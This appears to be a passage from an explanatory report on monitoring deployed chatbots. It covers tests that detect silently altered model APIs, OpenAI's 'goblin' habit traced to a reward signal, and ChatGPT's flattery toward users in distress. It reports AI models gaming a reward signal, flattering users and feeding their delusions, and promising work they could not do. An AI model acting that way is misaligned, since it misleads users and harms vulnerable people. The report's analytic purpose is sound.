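The brevity instruction was live for four days, or 200 tasks. The threshold would then be about 7%, so the tracker would almost certainly have missed a 3% decline. The lowered effort lasted long enough for a 3% decline to show, but only after several weeks. The reasoning bug would probably not have shown up at all, since there is no reason to leave a benchmark session idle for an hour.

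Running more tasks costs more money. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) mention in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that an earlier project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Model Equality Testing

A benchmark records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the wording of answers instead. Their two-sample test takes one set of answers from a reference model and another from the service being tested, and calculates how likely it is that both came from the same source. The reference answers can come from a copy of the model that the tester runs, or from the same service at an earlier date.

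Suppose that two answers to the same prompt count as similar to the extent that they have the same token in the same position. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is then

distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

For example, if answers within each set match in 20 positions on average and answers from different sets match in 17, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about 20 and the distance about zero. (The numbers are invented.)

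To find out whether a distance of 6 is more than chance would produce, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, and calculate the distance again. If only ten of a thousand random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the probability of such a result by chance is about 1%.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected altered models at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. The test was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in precision, to 16-bit numbers.

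Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had published, and each check cost less than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test, while Together AI passed them all. Gao and colleagues disclose that their co-author Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, and say that no provider learned of the work before its release.

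A different distribution of answers isn't necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services' answer distributions correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the test to firms that resell access to models such as GPT-5, warns that passing it doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the prompts the tester tried.

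The test would also have had trouble detecting the misrouting of August 2025. The statistic is a squared distance, so if a share *s* of the answers comes from a different source, the statistic is *s*² times what it would be if all of them did. A 16% share gives 2.6% of the full value, and a 0.8% share gives 0.0064%. Because routing was sticky, a tester whose requests kept going to the wrong servers could have seen a large change, while nearly everybody else saw none.

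### Newer tests for changed models

Later methods are cheaper, more sensitive or better suited to faults that affect only some of the traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares a service with an authentic copy of the model run by the tester, and avoids patterns of questions that a dishonest provider could recognise. The test works for Llama but not for Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights.

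Chauvin and colleagues use log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible tokens. They send a single letter, "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat this several times, average the log probabilities for each token, and compare the averages with earlier ones. In their comparison of methods, accuracy is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

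| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The method can detect a single step of further training. In more than four months of hourly tests on 189 services, it flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. However, only 23% of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

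Most of the same team removed this requirement a few months later. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two tokens. The answer to such a prompt varies even when the service is set to always pick the most likely token. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and one token then wins every time. Three identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, since an even tie produces them a quarter of the time. The probability of this happening by chance on five independent prompts is about one in a thousand.

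This costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods that use only the text. The team followed 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change coincided with an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had replaced an older Mistral model with an entirely different one.

*API-TAIL* (2026) is the closest match for partial faults. Instead of comparing averages, it looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model. It is meant to catch providers who secretly send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Misrouting looks much the same from outside, but a tester would presumably need a way to calculate how unusual an answer is for Claude.

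All these tests have to allow for a lot of harmless variation. OpenAI attaches a code to some API responses that identifies the server configuration behind them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by repeatedly sending the same prompt to six model names. Their paper, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, reports 37 to 223 distinct codes per name, even for dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. Many of these differences may have no visible effect. Chauvin and colleagues found no change in any of the 19 OpenAI services they tracked in 2025, though they tested in different months.

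An outsider also can't tell a fault from a deliberate improvement or a security fix. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The team suggests that providers run the log-probability test themselves. Providers could then look up what they had changed that day.

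## The goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5 models, 2025 and 2026

Over several releases, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, usually as metaphors. Each of Claude's faults, by contrast, began with a particular change to the service. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the goblin habit started with GPT-5.1, or perhaps earlier. A single mention did no harm and some people found it charming, so OpenAI did not treat the habit as a problem for about four months.

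| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 and later counts its creature words |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking arrives in ChatGPT, and goblins increase sharply |
| 17 March | OpenAI retires ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 arrives in ChatGPT |
| By 28 April | People find an instruction against goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| 29 April | OpenAI explains the cause |

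### The first count

Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for the check to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI understandably didn't find these figures especially alarming. A rise of 175% means the word "goblin" appeared 2.75 times as often. If one answer in 10,000 had contained it before (an invented figure, since OpenAI gives no absolute rates), fewer than three in 10,000 would contain it afterwards, which is too few to justify rolling back a model. But OpenAI could have kept counting the word every week with little effort, and looked again if the number kept rising. It doesn't mention doing so. Staff and users were the ones who noticed the next big increase, which came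 with GPT-5.4.

In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a post on the forum Hacker News, the user pants2 quoted three mentions of goblins from four messages, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". pants2 estimated that over half of conversations included a goblin or gremlin. This was one person's impression, but the post linked to Reddit threads with the same complaint. One commenter suggested that OpenAI had added a watermark and made it too obvious, and another that such metaphors pack a lot of meaning into one word. They could not check these explanations because only OpenAI could examine the training.

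### Tracing the goblins to a reward signal

ChatGPT users can choose a personality, an option that OpenAI had promised after the flattering GPT-4o update. The system prompt for the Nerdy personality told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to make "playful use of language". When OpenAI sorted goblin mentions by personality, much as a developer can sort complaints by server pool, it found that Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblins. Dividing each group's share of goblins by its share of responses gives

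Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 26.7

all other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 ≈ 0.342

ratio: 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

The word "goblin" was therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI reasoned that the word would have spread more evenly if the models had simply picked up an internet trend.

PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives the change for each personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

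| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Decrease |

The clue would have been much weaker a few months earlier, with GPT-5.2. The rate of goblin mentions in the Nerdy personality had since risen about 40-fold. If the rate in all other responses rose by 64%, as it did in the default personality, then Nerdy's rate with GPT-5.2 was only about three times that of other responses (78 × 1.64 ÷ 39.8).

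The Nerdy prompt explained some of the playfulness, but goblins had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. It used Codex to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. Keeping the task the same matters because a fantasy story may contain goblins and score well for good reasons.

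The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets that produces 76.2% is 21, with the signal favouring the creatures in 16. If each dataset were a coin toss, the signal would favour the creatures in at least 16 of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. A search through many reward signals could still produce such a result by chance, but coincidence is unlikely here because this signal belonged to the personality where OpenAI had already found most of the goblins.

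The comparison can't show that the word "goblin" itself earned the reward. The signal may have favoured playful answers in general, which may mention goblins more often. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same answer and scoring both versions, but it doesn't report such a test. The training encouraged the word in either case, but the difference matters for the repair because a signal that rewards playfulness could encourage another odd word next.

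### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature words also became more common in answers without that prompt, by nearly the same relative proportion. All of the personalities use the same model weights, which the prompts don't change. Training that makes mentions of goblins more likely under one prompt can therefore make them more likely under the others.

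OpenAI then reused some of the model's own answers as training material, which created a loop:

1. The reward signal favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of these answers for supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which the model learns to imitate examples.
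5. The model then produces the word even more readily.

Once a word like "goblin" is in the training examples, a later model can learn the habit from them without the original reward. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

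How much the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality is less certain. In the training samples, mentions of goblins rose by similar proportions with and without the Nerdy prompt, but among live users they rose by 3,881% in Nerdy and 64% in the default personality. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. People who choose Nerdy may ask different questions, and the training samples may not resemble real conversations.

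One outsider doubted that training caused the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports short tests with ten runs per model. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. It also mentioned no goblins in ten replies about fantasy and adventure. The post presents these results as evidence against a training artefact and slightly favours another explanation, that the model has a weak tendency to mention goblins which coding personas sometimes bring out.

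These tests were poorly suited to detecting the habit, which mostly appeared as metaphors in answers about something else. They were also small. If one answer in 100 contained a goblin, a set of ten answers would include at least one only about 10% of the time. Arena, a site where people compare AI models, had much more traffic to search. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena's announcement of a chart of creature words in successive GPT models and treats the chart as evidence that the habit was real.

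### Suppressing the goblins and removing their cause

| Correction | Effect | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy personality | Removed the setting with the most goblins | The habit in other personalities |
| Remove the reward signal | Stopped later training from rewarding creatures | What existing models had already learned |
| Filter creature words from training data | Made it harder for new models to copy the habit | Any odd words that OpenAI had not identified |
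| Add an instruction to Codex | Discouraged creatures in Codex | The habit itself, and its effects in other products |

Of these measures, retiring the Nerdy personality helped ChatGPT users soonest, and it came 12 days after GPT-5.4's release. Nerdy users moved to the default personality. If they then met goblins only as often as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%, and OpenAI did see a drop. In its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI explained the change at the time as a way to "simplify options and improve response quality" and did not mention goblins.

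Removing the reward signal and filtering the data addressed the cause only in models that OpenAI had not yet trained. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees noticed its habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. Delaying and retraining the model would have been a lot of trouble for a harmless habit. OpenAI instead added an instruction to the Codex prompt.

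The instruction began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" but made an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's question. It appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions that OpenAI published with Codex's code, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, posted the line on 28 April. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) suggests that the public discussion led OpenAI to publish its explanation the next day.

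An instruction like this suppresses the habit without removing its cause, so the habit can return wherever the instruction is missing. *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026), in The Indian Express, reports that GPT-5.5 called software bugs gremlins and goblins when people used it with OpenClaw, a separate tool for running AI agents. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblin references back.

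PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid solution" and asked whether OpenAI had addressed the root cause. OpenAI had not done so for GPT-5.5, and the instruction was a reasonable stopgap. It had tried to fix the cause for later models, but no goblin count for a model after GPT-5.5 seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the fix worked.

Prompts can also change answers in ways that nobody intended. In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, GPT-5.5 answered that goblins were bad in all ten trials without a system prompt, and that they were good in all ten with the Codex prompt. The test used the entire Codex prompt, so it doesn't show which instructions reversed the answer.

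### From goblins to harmful drift

A harmful habit could spread in the same way. Suppose a reward signal for a "confident" personality slightly favoured answers that left out warnings. Other personalities might then start leaving them out too, and later models could learn the habit from answers reused in training. Users who had never chosen the confident personality would get worse answers, and retiring that personality would not fully fix the problem.

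OpenAI apparently had no test or reward signal that discouraged mentions of goblins before it found the cause. Developers do train and test models against many kinds of harm, which might stop a harmful habit early. The goblin case can't show how well those defences would work, because the habit wasn't a harm they were designed to catch.

Goblins were also unusually easy to find because the word is rare in ordinary answers, a text search can count it, and people remember seeing it. But a word count could still miss some cases. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes how OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

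With a subtler fault, each release may differ too little from the last for anyone to notice. Suppose that a model endorses users' mistaken medical beliefs in 2% of relevant conversations, and that the rate rises by a fifth with each of the next four releases:

| Version | Rate | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | – | – |
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
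| 3 | 2.9% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 4.1% | 0.7 points | 2.1 points |

If the developer grades 1,000 conversations per version, chance can produce a difference of 1.3 to 1.7 points between consecutive versions. Every release would therefore pass a comparison with its predecessor, even though the rate had doubled by the fifth version. Comparing the fifth version with the first would reveal the change, because the difference of 2.1 points is larger than the 1.5 or so that chance could explain. A developer therefore needs to compare each new model with an old, fixed baseline as well as with the previous model. It also has to use the same grader throughout, or regrade the old answers, because a new grader can hide a drift or make one appear where there is none.

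This works only if the developer already knows what to measure. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI has tried for finding faults nobody has named yet. AI judges search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused it. Other AI models group the results into common themes.

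The judges found that ChatGPT had responded to one ambiguous request by writing a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows. In another case, it had promised to work in the background, which it could not do. In a third, it had ended eight messages in a row with the same offer instead of taking the obvious next step. One such offer is harmless, as is one mention of a goblin, but the repetition annoys people.

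Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, so a worsening mood is a useful but weak sign. If mood worsened in a tenth of all conversations (an invented share) and violations were twice as common there as in the rest, those conversations would contain only about 18% of the violations. The judges also caught some faults that users did not appear to notice, but the search begins with a user whose mood got worse, so it would probably miss most cases of a fault that people enjoy, such as flattery.

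## ChatGPT and users in mental distress

Warmth and flattery can do far more serious harm than goblins. Hundreds of warm replies can help a lonely person build a delusion or withdraw from friends, though each reply looks harmless on its own. In 2025, reports emerged that this had happened to some ChatGPT users. Most of the early evidence came from outside OpenAI. When the company made ChatGPT cooler and more careful, many people complained about that too.

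### Warnings, lawsuits and repairs

As early as 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard wrote in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. *Scientific American* describes a researcher's analysis of posts by users of Replika, a companion app launched in 2017. Many praised its support, but the app had encouraged some users to harm themselves.

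| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Users email OpenAI's leaders about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT |
| May and June | Rolling Stone and the New York Times report on users who became delusional while talking to ChatGPT |
| 4 August | OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency |
| 7 August | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default model |
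| 26 August | The parents of Adam Raine sue OpenAI |
| 2 September | OpenAI announces parental controls and special handling of sensitive conversations |
| 11 September | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into seven companies |
| 3 October | OpenAI updates GPT-5 to respond better to distress |
| 27 October | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of distress |
| 6 November | Seven more lawsuits follow |
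| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

In March, Altman received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, he forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to look into it. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem four to five months later and made the main repair to the model two months after that. It is hard to say when the fault first reached users, because GPT-4o's tone had changed over several updates.

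The Raines' son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. If that is true, OpenAI had an internal signal months before the lawsuit.

On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. In court in November, it denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that the teenager had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' accounts of what ChatGPT wrote could be accurate, because a model that recommends a helpline in one reply can still write something harmful in another.

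Four of the seven November lawsuits concern people who died by suicide, and the other three concern people who say ChatGPT drove them into delusions or breakdowns. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. The FTC's inquiry ordered the companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children, but did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

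Lawsuits are among the slowest signals, but in cases like these they can provide context that faster signals lack, because a family with access to the account can read months of conversation from start to finish. A moderator who receives one flagged message can't see what led to it.

### Why ratings and message filters miss slow harm

Thumbs ratings miss this kind of harm, much as they missed flattery, because someone who believes ChatGPT has helped them discover a secret of the universe will probably rate it well. If that person later ends up in hospital, the ratings still don't fall, because the person has stopped using ChatGPT.

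A filter that reads one message at a time has a different problem, because many early signs of a crisis also occur in ordinary conversations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ambiguous remark, such as one about feeling watched, appears in 1% of most people's messages and 5% of the messages from somebody who is becoming delusional. If the filter raised an alarm at every such remark, 87% of ordinary users would set it off at least once in 200 messages (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

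Counting such remarks works much better. Over 200 messages, an ordinary user makes two on average and a person in trouble makes ten. An alarm that goes off after eight would catch nearly 80% of the people in trouble and only about 0.1% of everybody else. But if 0.07% of users were in trouble, only about a third of the alarms would be correct. The developer would also have to connect messages across days or weeks, and so keep a running record of people's mental state.

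Long conversations also give the model more opportunities to fail. If it gives a harmful reply to 1% of sensitive messages, a conversation with 100 such messages has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The same model would score 99% on a test of single replies. OpenAI says safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, which would raise the risk further.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out one remedy, to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. In late September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that when a conversation turns emotional, ChatGPT may switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 that handles such topics with more care (reproduced in Willison, 2025). It decides separately for each message and then switches back. Turley was responding to GPT-4o users who had noticed the change and reacted strongly. The system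 helps when a message is obviously sensitive, but a delusion that has grown out of a chat about mathematics may never trigger the switch.

Outside researchers can sometimes follow the same people for longer. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of the public Reddit activity of nearly 2,000 Replika users. The app could support people, but its use coincided with more signs of distress in their language. Talayeh Aledavood of Aalto University, who discussed the results, believes that unfailing support makes human relationships seem more demanding, so people gradually stop reaching out. People may also have turned to the app because their lives were already getting worse.

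### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of distress. To produce the estimates, the company wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, checked its definitions with outside clinicians and looked for matches in real traffic. The right-hand column is based on the 800 million weekly users that heise online assumes in *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions*.

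| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in several rows of the table, so the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million people. heise online wrote of 1.2 million conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users, each of whom may have many conversations. *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (Edwards, 2025) correctly refers to users. By comparison, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Most people in the table probably had no such crisis, but the press would have missed most of those who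 did.

The small share of messages that show signs of distress helps explain why these users are so hard to find. If users with signs of psychosis or mania write about as many messages as other users, only one in seven of their messages shows such a sign (0.01 ÷ 0.07). If they write more, the proportion is lower. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

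OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It accepts some false alarms to find more real cases, and because the signs are so rare, even small error rates can noticeably change the estimates. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 5,000, for example, 160,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row would be false alarms, leaving 400,000 real cases. If the system also missed 30% of real cases, the true number would be about 570,000 (400,000 ÷ 0.7), so the two errors would nearly cancel out. OpenAI doesn't publish either error rate, and the true number could be well above or below its estimate.

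The table's figures also aren't a count of people harmed by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and some may have got useful help. Estimating exposure would require knowing how often ChatGPT answered them badly, but OpenAI reports only relative changes. The October update cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in live traffic by an estimated 65% in conversations about mental health and suicide, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. A 65% cut could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

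More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. Those who compared replies from different models found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the scores depend partly on who is judging. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's replies were acceptable, up from 77% for the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI also reports over 95% reliability in a new set of long conversations that it chose because they were likely to go wrong.

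Not everyone found that GPT-5 had made ChatGPT safer. Researchers at Hugging Face reported that the original GPT-5 set fewer boundaries on sensitive prompts than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and referred users to human help less often, according to Particle News' *OpenAI refines GPT-5 after backlash, flags faster path to GPT-6*. GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o did, but that didn't ensure it would respond well to someone in a crisis.

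### Grief after the move to GPT-5

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users mourned. *The GPT-4o Shock*, a study of English and Japanese comments, quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and asked to have the old model back.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues measured this reaction in a study for *Nature Human Behaviour*. They analysed 54,861 posts from ChatGPT and Replika communities on Reddit, as Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* reports. For each product, they compared the 30 days before a major update with the 30 days after. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and recorded any mention of loss or mental health.

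| Community | Update | Negative before | Negative after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Removal of erotic role-play, February 2023 | 13% | 38% |
| ChatGPT | Launch of GPT-5, August 2025 | 20% | 33% |

Users also expressed sadness and anger about loss more often, writing that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed such a loss also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". For Replika, the figure was about 20%.

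Chance can't explain the 13-point rise for ChatGPT. Even with only 2,000 posts on each side of the launch, random variation would account for less than three points. A general souring of opinion can't explain much of it either. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a separate study of Reddit, found that the negative share of posts about OpenAI grew by an average of 0.116 percentage points a week between late 2022 and late 2025. That comes to half a point over the 30 days between the midpoints of De Freitas's two periods. The same study found that the negative share fell by 4.4 points on average around Anthropic's releases, so people don't always react badly to a new model.

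It is much less clear how many people were unhappy. Reddit users choose to post, and De Freitas expects them to react more strongly than the average person. The share of negative posts can also rise without anybody changing their mind. If a community writes 800 neutral or positive posts a day and 200 negative ones, and the unhappy people start writing twice as much, the negative share rises from 20% to 33%. The study also measured language, which can't establish whether anybody became ill.

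Some of the anger had little to do with attachment. GPT-5 had launched with faults, and some commenters quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* complained of weak reasoning and contradictions. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a separate analysis of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest, which found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% of them. The analysis concluded that the decisive cause was the loss of choice, since OpenAI had removed GPT-4o for most users without asking them.

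The Replika case suggests that such reactions can last. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection*, a research review, notes that negative posts remained more common for close to a month. In a survey soon after the update, users who felt that their companion had become somebody else reported more mourning and worse mental health. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, suggests that people give some features more weight than others when judging whether a companion is still the same. A shared history may matter more than a voice, for example. If so, a developer might be able to change a companion's risky behaviour while keeping the features people recognise it by, but nobody has tested the theory directly.

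De Freitas recommends that companies minimise updates that change a model's warmth. With GPT-4o, however, the warmth was part of the problem. OpenAI compromised by giving paying users access to GPT-4o again and making GPT-5 sound less robotic. This restored users' choice but kept the older model in use for another six months. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is probably several hundred thousand people.

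Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, expect such endings to become more common as regulators demand protection for vulnerable users. They found that no platform had deliberately designed a way to end these relationships.

### Complaints about later repairs

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone again in November 2025 with GPT-5.1, which was more casual and chatty. VICE's *OpenAI Updated ChatGPT to a New, Chattier Attitude. Again* (2025) initially found it no more sycophantic. Users of GPT-5.2 then complained that ChatGPT was patronising. It told people who only wanted information to "take a breath" or assured them that they were not broken, and some users cancelled their subscriptions. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant and promised that it "reduces the cringe", as Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* (2026)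 reports.

A model that treats calm users as distressed is sending false alarms directly to those users. Suppose that a model gives soothing advice to 90% of the 1.2 million weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and wrongly to 2% of everybody else. The advice would reach about 1.1 million people who might need it and 16 million who don't, and most complaints would come from the 16 million. If OpenAI responded only to the number of complaints, it would make the model less attentive to distress, and the people in danger might never complain about that change.

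Repairs can also affect abilities they weren't meant to change. After the October 2025 update, GPT-5 answered 44% of 4,000 factual questions correctly, down from 46%, and its hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%, according to OpenAI's addendum reporting the results. With that many questions, the three-point rise is probably more than chance, though it is small compared with the improvement on the mental health tests. The questions are deliberately hard, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

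OpenAI made a similar trade on 29 October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model that ChatGPT uses for free and low-cost accounts. Infobae (2026) reports that the new version gives shorter and less flattering answers. It also makes factual errors more often than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI's safety document shows those error rates only in a chart, but gives figures for its health tests:

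| Test | 7 October | 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The new version's MentalHealthBench score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain, chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more about one time in 40. An update meant to make ChatGPT less flattering therefore seems to have made it slightly worse at handling mental health conversations, at least on this test.

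It is difficult to judge whether the trade was worthwhile, because there is less evidence of the benefit than of the cost. According to the website Mixed, cited by Infobae, OpenAI's note on the update contains no sample conversations and no comparison of how much each version flatters. The choice of baseline also matters, because comparing October only with August would show progress and miss what happened in between. The new Luna still makes fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model, which had itself improved on its predecessor. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that on an internal test, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

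### Telling harm from the loss of a harmful habit

A developer can't separate these complaints by counting them or measuring how angry they are. "ChatGPT convinced my brother that he is a prophet" and "you killed my friend" are both negative posts, but the first describes harm from warm, agreeable answers, and the second might come from someone the repair was meant to protect.

One clue is who is complaining. When a model feeds someone's delusions, that person often doesn't think anything is wrong, so relatives, doctors and lawyers are more likely to report the harm. Users who have lost a favourite personality usually complain themselves. The clue isn't reliable, because some people recover from delusions and then describe what happened to them, as several plaintiffs in the November lawsuits did.

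The conversations themselves are better evidence. A developer could take the messages that led to complaints, generate replies with both the old and the new version, and ask clinicians to judge the replies without knowing which version produced them. If the clinicians prefer the new replies, users probably miss a behaviour that the developer removed for good reason. If they find that the new model treats a calm person as a patient, the repair has introduced a new fault. Since clinicians disagree about a quarter of the time, this test would need many conversations and more than one judge for each.

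Factual errors are easier to check. When users complain that a less flattering model is also less accurate, the developer can run the same factual tests on both versions, as OpenAI did with Luna. The results supported such a complaint, even though OpenAI had reduced flattery intentionally.

Complaints about a lost personality should fade as people adapt, while reports of harm should continue for as long as the harmful behaviour does, so tracking both over time may help tell them apart. But complaints also fade when unhappy users leave. To find out whether users adapted or left, the developer would have to follow the people who left, or introduce the change in stages and compare the groups for several months. If OpenAI had staged the change with GPT-4o, it would have had to leave some people on the riskier model during the comparison.

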